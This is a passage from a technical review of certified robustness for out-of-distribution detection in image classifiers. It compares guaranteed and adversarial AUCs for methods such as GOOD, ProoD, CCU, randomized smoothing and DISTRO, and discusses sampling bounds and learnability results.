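The discriminator alone works poorly for CIFAR-10. It is guaranteed to reject 12.5% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 5% for random rejection, but it accepts 83.9% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images. The guarantee is stronger for flowers, at 34.8% rejected, although ProoD rejects far more flowers when there is no attack. Meinke and colleagues conclude that no current method can provide useful guarantees on this measure.

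A later evaluation, in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, seems to contradict this but is probably weak evidence about near OOD images. It reports an average guaranteed false positive rate of 72.45% for the released GOOD80 model and 100% for the released ProoD model. Two of the eight test sets were random noise, for which GOOD80's bounds are very low. If GOOD80 had certified all the noise and none of the photographs, its average would have been 75%.

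The same evaluation gives 91.9% for a retrained ProoD. That figure may be unreliable, because the accompanying results list a guaranteed AUC of 97.6 for ATOM and an adversarial AUC of 62.8, even though a sound bound cannot give a guaranteed AUC above the adversarial one.

### Beyond the training radius

The guarantees for near OOD images fall further at radii larger than the one used in training, but they do not collapse at once.

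| Model and OOD test images | Training radius | Test radius | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD80: CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 36.0 | 32.6 |
| GOOD100: CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 47.9 | 46.5 |
| ProoD: CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 8/255 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| ProoD: flowers | 0.01 | 8/255 | 45.0 | 42.8 |
| GOOD100: handwritten letters | 0.3 | 0.4 | 39.1 | 0.8 |

Tripling the radius lowers GOOD80's guaranteed AUC by about 10 points and ProoD's by about 7. On flowers, ProoD's guaranteed AUC falls by almost 15 points. Except on the letters, the adversarial and guaranteed values stay within four points of each other, so most of the decline comes from the models actually being easier to fool at the larger radius.

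ACET's adversarial AUC against CIFAR-100 declines faster, from 74.5 at a radius of 0.01 to 34.5 at 0.03, which is below GOOD100's guarantee at that radius. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that GOOD often overtakes ACET at larger radii.

Loose bounds may matter more for the house-number classifier. GOOD100's adversarial and guaranteed AUCs against CIFAR-100 are nearly equal at the training radius, but at twice that radius they are 91.7 and 80.6.

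### Why the guarantees are weak

We can see where the guarantee is lost by splitting the gap between the guaranteed AUC and 100 into three parts. Some pairs are in the wrong order even without an attack, and an attack reverses others. The remaining pairs are unresolved because no attack has reversed them and the certificates do not rule out that one could.

| Model and task | Wrong without an attack | Reversed by the attack | Unresolved | Guaranteed AUC |
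|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD80, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 14.4 | 37.4 | 5.9 | 42.3 |
| GOOD100, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 30.0 | 15.3 | 0.5 | 54.2 |
| ProoD, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 10.2 | 43.0 | 0.7 | 46.1 |
| ProoD's discriminator alone, same task | 37.1 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 57.1 |
| GOOD100, digits against handwritten letters | 1.0 | 45.2 | 50.5 | 3.3 |

The ProoD rows are for the models trained with OpenImages. At least four things could cause these losses.

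A low upper bound on confidence is sometimes impossible in principle. If the ball around an OOD image contains a real image of a dog, and the classifier is 95% confident that it shows a dog, every sound upper bound for the ball is at least 95%. In the extreme case, the OOD image itself could pass for a member of a known class, as a handwritten l can pass for a 1.

This probably explains only a small part of the losses. At ε = 0.01, a CIFAR-10 photograph lies in the ball around a CIFAR-100 photograph only if all 3,072 values agree to within 0.01, which would make the two near-duplicates. The radius of 0.3 for digits allows much larger changes, but a white stroke can only darken to 0.7 and a black background can only brighten to 0.3, so a letter normally remains visible. Only a few letters are easy to mistake for digits. The 26 letter classes are equally common in the test set, so even if every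 i and l counted as a 1, the guaranteed AUC could still be 92.

Leaving similar classes out of the test set doesn't improve the guarantees either. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 models on ImageNet photographs after excluding classes that were the same as, or similar in meaning to, a CIFAR-10 class. GOOD80's guaranteed AUC was 42.3, the same as for CIFAR-100.

The training outliers from Tiny Images include dogs and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 classes, and training on them forces GOOD to lower its confidence on CIFAR-10 (section 4). This is a likely reason why GOOD100 has so many pairs in the wrong order before any attack.

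The same overlap may also hurt ProoD. For CIFAR-100 images, its discriminator alone has a guaranteed AUC of 61.0 when trained with Tiny Images and 57.1 with OpenImages. But the complete model's guarantee is lower with Tiny Images (41.9) than with OpenImages (46.1), although both versions use a bias shift of 3. This may be because the classifier trained with Tiny Images is less confident about CIFAR-10, since its training outliers show many of the same objects.

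For Restricted ImageNet, Meinke and colleagues could use the ImageNet labels to keep the known classes out of the training outliers. ProoD then had a guaranteed AUC of 57.5 against flowers, a difficult test because the known classes include insects, which are often photographed on flowers. This is better than the result for CIFAR-100, but the removal of known classes may not be the only reason, because the image size, classes and discriminator also differ.

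ProoD's main problem is that its certified discriminator separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs poorly. When an attacker makes the classifier fully confident, only the discriminator can keep the final confidence low. The discriminator's AUC is 62.9 on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, and the guaranteed AUC cannot exceed that under any certificate.

Outlier exposure, which doesn't need tight interval bounds, reaches an AUC of 91.1 on the same task with the same outliers, so the images are not too similar to separate. The discriminator's guaranteed AUC is also consistently low across training runs, so bad luck in training doesn't explain it. In five runs with Tiny Images, it averaged 61.6, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The ten discriminators of different sizes from section 5 all had guaranteed AUCs between about 58 and 63 against CIFAR-100.

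For ProoD against CIFAR-100, loose IBP bounds lower the guaranteed AUC by at most 0.7 points. IBP guarantees 46.1, and even a perfect verifier could not guarantee more than the adversarial AUC of 46.8. A substantially better guarantee requires a different trained network.

The bound for an individual image can still be loose. If an attack raises the confidence on an OOD image above that of every CIFAR-10 image, that OOD image contributes nothing to either AUC, however loose its bound is.

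A large gap is harder to interpret. The later attack on the released GOOD80 model was weaker than the earlier one, as with house numbers in section 4, and would leave a gap of about 21 points on CIFAR-100 instead of 6. Meinke and colleagues suggest that GOOD is harder to attack because the search has to raise the confidence in an essentially random class. For handwritten letters, half of all pairs are unresolved, and either a tighter verifier or a stronger attack could considerably reduce that share.

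Tighter verification might also help when the classifier is robust, like the adversarially trained one in section 5. When that classifier was combined with the discriminator and tested on CIFAR-100, the AUC was 82.9 without an attack and 75.6 with one, but the guaranteed AUC was only 14.3. A method that could also bound the classifier's confidence might close much of the 61-point gap between the AUC under attack and the guaranteed AUC, if the attacks came close to the worst case.

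## From certified inputs to a distribution nobody has sampled

The guarantees so far all concern images that somebody had already collected, and they prove very little about any others.

At ε = 0.01, a second photograph of the chimpanzee from section 1 lies outside the ball around the first if even one pixel value differs by three or more of the 255 brightness levels. Certifying more images adds little coverage, because each ball fills less than one part in 10^5219 of the space of possible images. Certifying all 50 million outliers in GOOD's training collection would still cover less than one part in 10^5211.

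GOOD can get low certified bounds on a dataset absent from its training, but this is an empirical pattern that no theorem guarantees. It may fail on the next dataset, as it did when the digit classifier in section 7 went from letters in computer fonts to handwritten ones.

IBP is fast enough to run on every incoming image, but doing so doesn't close the gap. If the bound for a new image is below the rejection threshold, the model's confidence on that image is too, so the system would have rejected it anyway. If an attacker has already altered an OOD image until its confidence is high, the bound around the altered image is at least as high, and an ordinary photograph of a dog would also have a high bound. The useful certificate is the one around the original image, which the system never receives. A low bound also doesn't prove that an image is OOD, since an unclear photograph of a cat could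 have one too.

### What a random sample adds

Random sampling can extend certificates to images that nobody has examined, provided they come from the same distribution. Fix the network, the radius and a confidence threshold, then draw n images independently from one OOD distribution and compute the certified bound for each. Let p be the share of the whole distribution with a bound below the threshold. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample overstates p by t or more:

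P(observed share − p ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t = √(ln 20 / (2n)), which is 0.039 for 1,000 images. If 900 of the 1,000 bounds are below the threshold, p is at least 86.1% with 95% confidence. An exact binomial calculation gives about 88.3%. If all 1,000 are below the threshold, p is at least about 99.7%, because for any smaller p the chance of that happening, p^1000, would be under 5%.

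In the first case, we can be 95% confident that for at least 86.1% of the distribution, no change to the image within the radius can raise the model's confidence to the threshold.

The calculation requires independent draws, so ten frames of one video don't count as ten images. It also requires choosing the threshold before looking at the sample. Most importantly, the distribution must stay the same. Suppose a fifth of later OOD images come from a new source. In the worst case, none of these has a low bound, and the guaranteed share drops from 86.1% to 0.8 · 86.1% = 68.9%. If all later images come from the new source, the guaranteed share is zero.

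### Sampling without labels

The OOD inputs that a system actually meets are hard to sample because they arrive unlabeled and mixed with familiar ones. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, found a way to use this unlabeled mixture. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability over the random sample, the error stays below a chosen limit.

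Their example is a survey of freshwater insects in which some specimens belong to species missing from the training data. The method needs a clean collection of known species, an unlabelled collection that also contains a share α of unknown ones ("aliens"), and a detector that gives every specimen an anomaly score. Let F_0, F_m and F_a be the shares of clean, mixed and alien specimens that score at most s. Then

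F_m(s) = (1 − α)·F_0(s) + α·F_a(s),

F_a(s) = (F_m(s) − (1 − α)·F_0(s)) / α.

Suppose aliens make up α = 10% of the mixed specimens, and 94% of the clean specimens and 85% of the mixed ones score at most s. Then we can calculate the fraction of aliens that score at most s without identifying any aliens: F_a(s) = (0.85 − 0.9·0.94)/0.1 = 0.04. Raising an alarm for scores above s therefore catches 96% of the aliens and wrongly flags 6% of the known insects.

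The algorithm chooses the highest threshold at which the estimated F_a is at most q. With probability at least 1 − δ, it catches a share of at least 1 − q − γ of the aliens if both collections have more than

n = ½ · ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/γ)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

members. With q, γ and δ all at 5%, a guarantee of catching 90% takes about 7,900 specimens per collection if half of the mixture is alien. It takes 315,000 if a tenth is alien and 34.6 million if a hundredth is. The formula is cautious. In one synthetic test with half aliens, Liu and colleagues used 10,000 points per collection and reached a detection rate that the theorem would have guaranteed only with about 451,000.

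The guarantee holds even with a poor detector, but a poor detector causes more false alarms. On six standard datasets, the false positive rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. The user must also know α or an upper limit on it. Overestimating α by at most one percentage point raised the false positive rate by 1 to 34 points.

The same subtraction should work with certified confidence bounds in place of anomaly scores. It would estimate the share of OOD inputs that a classifier is guaranteed to reject under attack, given the right α and a mixture that nobody has tampered with. But the OOD inputs must come from one fixed distribution, and Liu and colleagues point out that this assumption is inappropriate when an adversary chooses them.

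### Bounding a probability by splitting the input space

Sampling leaves a small chance of error. Probabilistic verification removes it, but requires a formula for the distribution of inputs. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a network's output has some property. They start with the whole input space as a single box and with the bounds 0 and 1, then repeat these steps:

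1. Take the boxes with the highest probability and bound the network's output on each, with IBP or a tighter method.
2. If the property holds throughout a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound.
3. If the property fails throughout a box, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound.
4. Otherwise, split the box in two along one input.

The boxes never overlap, and the algorithm counts a box only after a proof, so the true probability always lies between the two bounds. Boetius and colleagues also proved that the bounds converge to the true probability under mild conditions.

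Suppose both inputs to the two-input network from section 2 are uniform between 0 and 1, and the property is a confidence below 70%, which means that the two logits differ by less than 0.847. The table shows what IBP proves when we halve every box along both inputs in each round.

| Boxes | Property proved | Property disproved | Bounds on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% to 100% |
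| 4 | 1 | 0 | 25% to 100% |
| 16 | 11 | 0 | 68.8% to 100% |
| 64 | 46 | 7 | 71.9% to 89.1% |

The true probability is 84.0%. Eleven of the 64 boxes remain undecided, and only these need further splitting.

Boetius and colleagues tested the method on networks that help crewless aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 units. The task was to bound how often a network breaks a safety rule when its inputs are uniformly distributed. The exact violation rates come from an older tool, ProVe_SLR.

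| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | Bounds after 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

These experiments bounded the networks with CROWN, the tighter method from section 3, and used plain intervals mainly to choose which input to split.

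The number of inputs limits the method more than the size of the network does. On networks that predict income from four census inputs, the method took about as long with up to 10,000 units in one layer, or with ten layers of ten units, as it did with small networks. On networks with ten units, it finished in under 30 minutes with up to seven inputs but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight inputs.

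Halving the range of each of the 3,072 inputs in a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2^3072 boxes. There is also no formula for the distribution of photographs. One could put an image generator with a few random inputs in front of the classifier and verify the two together, but the result would hold only for pictures from that generator, and the bounds would have to stay tight through both networks.

### When OOD detection can be learned

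Sampling and probabilistic verification both require the user to specify the OOD distribution or sample from it. A question in learning theory is whether a detector can learn from in-distribution examples alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) consider families of possible pairs of in-distribution and OOD distributions. Detection is learnable for a family if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the family.

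If the family contains every possible pair of in-distribution and OOD distribution, detection is not learnable. The same in-distribution is then paired with many OOD distributions, some of which overlap with it. An input in the overlap should count as familiar in one case and as OOD in another, and nothing in the training sample shows which case applies.

Forbidding overlap between the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data does not guarantee that detection is learnable either. Fang and colleagues proved that, for detectors built from sufficiently large fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, with 256^3072 possible images at CIFAR-10's size, but that is little reassurance in practice because an algorithm can succeed on a finite set simply by accepting the images it has already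 seen and rejecting all others.

Other positive results need more specific assumptions. If the family has finitely many in-distributions, OOD detection is learnable exactly when, for each in-distribution, a single detector can be nearly optimal both on its inputs and on every OOD distribution that may be paired with it. Detection is also learnable on a bounded set of inputs if every OOD input is at least some fixed distance from the in-distribution. Fang and colleagues classify this as far OOD detection and call it an open question whether near OOD detection is feasible.

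Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish uniform from non-uniform learning. In uniform learning, the necessary sample size is known in advance, while in non-uniform learning the algorithm always finishes but may need more examples for some distributions than for others.

| Assumption, besides no overlap | Non-uniform | Uniform |
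|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Known minimum distance | yes | if the in-distribution has a known maximum diameter |
| Smooth density for either distribution | yes | if the in-distribution has a known maximum diameter |
| Convex in-distribution | no, with two or more inputs | no, with two or more inputs |
| Convex in-distribution with a density | yes | no, with two or more inputs |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The counterexample uses very simple detectors that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. All the OOD inputs equal the excluded number, which may be impossible to identify from in-distribution examples. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that without further assumptions, no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) for all pairs, where α is the share of OOD inputs. That is 25% if half the inputs are OOD.

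The algorithm for the second row draws a ball around every training example, with the known minimum distance τ as its radius, and accepts only inputs inside a ball. No OOD input can be inside one. With balls of radius τ − ε, this detector would also reject every OOD input that an attacker had moved by at most ε, so it would have the guarantee for unseen distributions that GOOD and ProoD lack. But it would have difficulty accepting familiar images, because a new photograph of a dog is far from all earlier ones in pixel space. With τ = 0.1, the space of CIFAR-sized images has 10^3072 cells that might each need a training example. Real photographs occupy very few of these cells, but the theorem doesn't give the number.

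The third row partly addresses near OOD inputs. A smooth density cannot jump from zero to a high value, so if the distributions don't overlap, little of the smooth one's probability mass lies close to the other. Nobody knows whether this is true of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Convexity seems less plausible for images, because the average of two photographs is usually not a natural photograph.

These theorems do not apply directly to GOOD or ProoD, which also learn from outliers. Outliers provide information about one OOD distribution, but inferring all the others remains a problem.

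### Whether low confidence is the right thing to certify

A certificate could hold for every OOD input and still bound the wrong quantity. Li and colleagues, whose cat-and-dog example appeared in section 1, argue that most detectors test whether the network is unsure of the class or whether its internal features look unusual. Neither is the same as testing whether the input comes from a different distribution.

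Experiments by Li and colleagues show errors in both directions. ImageNet photographs with several objects are familiar but ambiguous, and confidence separated them from OOD images with an AUC of only about 60. Across 14 ImageNet models, logit-based scores accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ones. Detection improved only slowly with model size. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, which no real detector could do. With the largest model they tested, its AUC on a difficult test set was still more than five points short of perfect.

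Adding a class for "anything else" trains a network to detect OOD inputs, but only using the outliers in its training set. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as OOD but did poorly on hamsters and mice.

Modelling only the in-distribution has a different flaw, because it ignores the density of OOD inputs. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and OOD inputs follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The value −3 is very rare among familiar inputs, yet it is about 3,000 times as likely to be familiar as OOD if both kinds are equally common. Detection should therefore use the ratio of the two densities. Zhang and Wischik also defend this likelihood ratio as a principled method in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD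 detection*.

ProoD has an advantage over GOOD here. GOOD certifies that no class gets high confidence, whereas ProoD's discriminator estimates the likelihood ratio between in-distribution and OOD data, and IBP bounds that estimate. But the OOD data in this ratio come from the training out-distribution, so the estimate may be poor for other OOD inputs, as it was for uniform noise.

I have found no convincing rebuttal of the argument by Li and colleagues, but there are reasons not to take it too far.

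Some failures come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test whose OOD set included a class from the training data, and correcting this raised the AUC from 32.6 to 91.1. The paper presents its finding as complementing the argument rather than refuting it. Plain confidence can also work well when the OOD images are easy. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), one ImageNet model had an AUC of 94.0 on iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, but only 76.9 on a harder set.

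How much the distinction matters also depends on what the system does with a rejected input. A diagnostic program that asks a doctor to check should probably do so for both ambiguous familiar images and unfamiliar ones. The distinction matters more when the two kinds of input call for different responses. *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (2026) tested standard scores on a network that knew five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The scores separated batches containing new classes from clean familiar batches with an AUC of at least 94, but the AUC was only 50 to 57 when the familiar images had altered brightness and colour. An operator relying on these scores could not reliably tell whether to add a class or adjust the camera.

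## Other ways to certify confidence and what they buy

IBP is one of several ways to bound a classifier's confidence around an OOD input. The alternatives work with other kinds of network, but most of them also cover a different set of changes to the input.

Several other methods use l2 balls, which contain every image within a given straight-line distance of the original. An l2 ball of radius 0.1 lets a single pixel value change by 0.1, ten times the limit in an l-infinity ball of radius 0.01. But if all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change equally, each can change by only 0.0018 in the l2 ball. Neither ball contains the other, so guaranteed AUCs for the two cannot be compared directly.

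### Density models attached to the classifier

The first certificates of low confidence around OOD inputs came from Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), mixes a classifier's probabilities with a uniform guess, as ProoD later did. In place of ProoD's discriminator it has two density models, one for the in-distribution and one for the training out-distribution:

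q(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)),

where λ is the assumed ratio of OOD to in-distribution inputs, set to 1 in the experiments. Each density is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of 100 bell-shaped bumps. Training adjusts their centres and widths together with the classifier.

The height of a bump depends only on the distance from its centre, which makes it easy to bound over a ball of radius R. No point in the ball is closer to a centre than the original distance minus R, or further away than the original distance plus R. Using the shortest distances for p_in and the longest for p_out gives an upper bound b on the ratio p_in/p_out, and therefore

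confidence anywhere in the ball ≤ 1/K + (K−1)/K · b/(b + λ).

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, there are ten classes, and each density is a Gaussian centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for p_in and 2 for p_out. The certified upper bound on confidence is 10.3% for inputs from 5 to 7. For inputs from 1 to 3, it is 81%, although even a fully confident classifier could reach only 62%. The bound is loose here because it combines the highest p_in with the lowest p_out, which occur at opposite ends of the interval.

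The bound does not depend on the classifier's weights, so the method works with any architecture, and a certificate only requires the distances to 200 centres. Meinke and Hein also keep every component of p_out at least twice as wide as the widest component of p_in. Far from the data, p_out then dominates and the confidence approaches 1/K. Their theorem gives an explicit distance at which this happens, unlike ProoD's theorem about distant inputs.

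CCU's distance gives less weight to changes along directions in which the training images vary more, such as overall brightness. The same step can count up to 1,000 times as much in one direction as in another, so CCU's balls are long, flat ellipsoids rather than l2 or l-infinity balls.

This is why converting the certificate to l-infinity balls makes it practically vacuous. An l-infinity ball of radius 0.01 around an image without very dark or very bright pixels contains a step of length 0.01 in every direction. An ellipsoid that contains this step along its thinnest direction can extend a length of 10 along its longest one, the same distance as changing all 3,072 values by 0.18. Such an ellipsoid is likely to reach inputs where p_in is high, and the bound there is close to 100%.

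Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CCU became overconfident on the altered chimpanzee image from section 1, and they describe its guarantees against l-infinity changes as weak.

CCU works well for inputs that look nothing like the data. Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise and computed the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence stays below 11% on CIFAR-10. They then attacked other detectors within the same balls. Outlier exposure's AUC fell to 0.0, while ACET's stayed at 99.9, though without any guarantee. The test favours CCU because its certificates determined the size of the balls. On unaltered CIFAR-100 images, CCU had an AUC of 94.2, about a point below outlier exposure. Meinke and colleagues later left CCU out of their comparison because it offers no advantage over outlier exposure except on very distant inputs.

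### Verifying a network after training

GOOD and ProoD train a network until its IBP bounds become tight. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) instead leaves the network unchanged and computes a tighter bound, using a method called the functional Lagrangian.

The method lets neighbouring layers disagree about the values passed between them, but charges a price for the disagreement. Any choice of prices gives a sound bound, and an optimiser searches for the prices that make it lowest. In the two-input network from section 2, let λ_1 and λ_2 be the prices on the hidden units h1 and h2. Then f2 − f1 is at most

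max over the IBP box of (h2 − h1 − λ_1·h1 − λ_2·h2) + max over the input ball of (λ_1·h1 + λ_2·h2).

With λ_1 = λ_2 = 0, the bound is the IBP bound of 0.7. With λ_1 = −0.5 and λ_2 = 0.5, the two maxima are 0.35 and 0.25, so the bound is 0.6. With λ_1 = −1 and λ_2 = 1, the maxima are 0 and 0.5, so the bound is 0.5, which is exact. The certified confidence falls from 66.8% to 62.2% without any change to the network.

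In general, the Lagrange multipliers can be arbitrary functions of a layer's values. The right functions make the bound exact, but finding them is intractable for real networks. For OOD detection, Berrada and colleagues used linear multipliers, which are equivalent to a linear relaxation of the kind discussed in section 6. They also solved the final softmax step exactly, which takes time proportional to 3^K for K classes. That factor is 59,049 for ten classes but about 5 · 10^47 for a hundred.

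The method also handles networks whose output is random. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and a dropout network switches off random units at each evaluation. Both average their predictions over this randomness, and the certificate bounds the average. The table gives the guaranteed AUC from the functional Lagrangian and from ordinary bound propagation. Bound propagation also supplied the intermediate bounds for both methods.

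| Task and network | l-infinity radius | Bound propagation | Functional Lagrangian | Adversarial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits against letters, small Bayesian network | 0.01 | 55.4 | 65.0 | 86.9 |
| Digits against letters, small Bayesian network | 0.05 | 18.9 | 36.1 | 88.8 |
| Digits against letters, dropout LeNet | 0.01 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 71.6 |
| Digits against letters, dropout LeNet | 0.05 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 44.0 |
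| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, dropout VGG-64 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 67.4 |

These are large improvements over the baseline, but the last radius is tiny. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, so the ball around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image. GOOD80 guarantees 42.3 on the same two datasets at ten times the radius. This comparison is fair even though the networks differ, because both figures are for l-infinity balls and shrinking GOOD80's ball could only raise its guarantee. Verification is also much slower than IBP, taking about seven minutes for the median image on the VGG-64 network, which has only half a million parameters.

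The weaker guarantee comes from the cancellation described in section 3, which makes the bounds on hidden units very wide in a network not trained for verification. Berrada and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend heavily on these intermediate bounds. Better Lagrange multipliers recover some of the lost precision, but training with IBP removes much of the cancellation. In the last row, the guaranteed AUC is 38 points below the adversarial AUC, so a tighter verifier could still help there, unlike with ProoD.

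Berrada and colleagues also certified an average over random noise instead of the worst change in a ball. For a digit classifier and noise of at most 0.04 per pixel, the guaranteed AUC was 23.2, compared with 5.4 for worst-case changes. The higher guarantee applies to noise that is independent across pixels and averages zero, which is a reasonable assumption for a noisy sensor but not for an attacker.

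### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies of the image, and uses the average result. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies slightly, so the new distribution still largely overlaps the old one. The average therefore cannot change much, however the network classifies individual copies.

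Researchers developed this argument for the predicted class. If a share p of all noisy copies gets the same label and p is above one half, no change with an l2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority vote. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, the certified radius is 0.32.

OOD detection needs an upper bound on confidence, which follows from the same reasoning. If a class has an average probability of p over the noisy copies, then anywhere within l2 distance r its average probability is at most

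Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

Suppose an OOD image has an average confidence of 15% under noise with σ = 0.12. Within an l2 distance of 0.06, the confidence is at most 29.6%. But covering an l-infinity ball of radius 0.01 around a CIFAR-10 image requires an l2 radius of r = 0.01 · √3072 = 0.554, which raises the bound to 99.98%. Increasing σ to 0.554 would lower the bound to 48.5% if the average confidence stayed at 15%, but that much noise would hide most of the image.

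The certificate holds only with high probability because the user has to estimate each average from a finite sample of noisy copies and allow for the sampling error. With 10,000 copies and a total failure probability of 0.1% across ten classes, Hoeffding's inequality adds 2.1 percentage points to each average before the formula above applies. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) divides the failure probability among the classes in the same way. Large radii need many samples. Certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000, according to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023). The guarantee also assumes that the random number generator is sound, and the same paper covers attacks on it.

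Randomized smoothing certifies only the smoothed classifier, so the deployed system also has to average its scores over noisy copies of each input. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, 2020) gets a tighter bound by using the distribution of the scores as well as their average, and certifies considerably larger radii. Its certificates keep confidence above a threshold. Applying the same argument to one minus the score would instead keep confidence below a threshold, as OOD detection requires.

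### Diffusion denoising and DISTRO

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which makes the averages uninformative, so diffusion-denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of the classifier. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images step by step, so it can also remove a known amount of noise. As *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes it, the user adds noise, picks the diffusion step with the matching noise level, denoises once, and passes the result to an existing classifier. Further denoising steps would let the diffusion model add details that were not in the original.

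DISTRO, the method of *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, adds such a denoiser to ProoD's classifier and keeps ProoD's discriminator. ProoD's l-infinity certificate already assumes that the classifier is fully confident, so the denoiser hardly changes the certificate. For CIFAR-10, the guaranteed AUC averaged over the test sets is 59.5 for DISTRO and 59.6 for ProoD.

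The denoiser appears to help a great deal under l-infinity attack. At a radius of 0.01, the average adversarial AUC is 83.2 for DISTRO and 64.2 for ProoD. On CIFAR-10 images attacked at 2/255, DISTRO's accuracy is 73.3% and ProoD's is 2.7%. Part of the improvement may come from weaker attacks, since the denoiser's randomness disturbs the gradients. When all methods used the same retrained architecture, the gain in adversarial AUC was smaller, at 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100.

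DISTRO's l2 results need more caution. For an image whose smoothed confidence p is above one half, its theorem states that within a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

confidence ≤ p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p).

The bound exceeds 100% once p is above about 66%, so it is informative only between 50% and 66%. A good detector gives most OOD images a confidence below 50%, where the theorem provides no certificate. The evaluation nevertheless gives every uncertified image a score of 0, the best possible score for an OOD image. It also scores in-distribution images by their upper bounds instead of their actual confidence. The reported guaranteed l2 AUC of 89.0 for DISTRO, against 52.4 for ProoD, is therefore not a lower limit on the worst-case AUC as section 2 defined it.

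The restriction to p above one half seems to be carried over from certifying classes. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes the usual procedure for that task, which abstains if the lower bound on the winning share is 50% or less, as makes sense for a majority vote. But the proof of DISTRO's theorem shows that the smoothed confidence can rise by at most √(2/π)/σ per unit of distance for every value of p. With a fixed radius, the method could therefore certify the low-confidence images too. For the image with 15% confidence and a radius of 0.06, this limit gives an upper bound of 54.9% on the confidence, and the formula with Φ gives 29.6%.

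Certification used 10,000 noisy copies per image. According to the paper, its l2 and l-infinity figures are not directly comparable. Meinke and colleagues mention an earlier use of smoothing for OOD detection, on a different type of model that performed much worse than the best detectors even without an attack.

### Recent detectors without certificates

Noisy copies can also make a detector harder to attack without providing a proof. ROSS, which Stoica and colleagues published in May 2026, computes an existing detection score on 25 copies with σ = 0.1. It takes the median S and the typical deviation from the median, D. OOD images tend to have less stable scores, so ROSS rewards stability, but only if the median is above a threshold T that 95% of in-distribution images pass:

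ROSS score = min(S, T) + max(0, S − T) · (1 + 0.05/D).

Without the condition, some OOD images with steady low scores would also get the bonus.

ROSS requires no retraining, and running the copies in one batch raised the time per image only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ROSS raised the average adversarial AUC of softmax confidence from 3.8 to 52.7. The best version reached 58.8. More noise improves robustness at first but harms ordinary detection. For one base score, the AUC without an attack fell from 91.2 at σ = 0.025 to 84.7 at 0.1 and 58.8 at 0.25.

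All these results come from attacks, most of them aimed at the underlying score instead of ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues also attacked the complete method and found those attacks weaker, but they tested them with only five copies at 4/255. A partial certificate seems possible, although Stoica and colleagues do not compute the bound it requires. By the smoothing argument, moving an image by an l2 distance of σ cannot raise the true median above the 84th percentile of the scores around the original. If that percentile is below T, the stability bonus cannot apply, and the ideal version of ROSS with unlimited copies would still reject the image.

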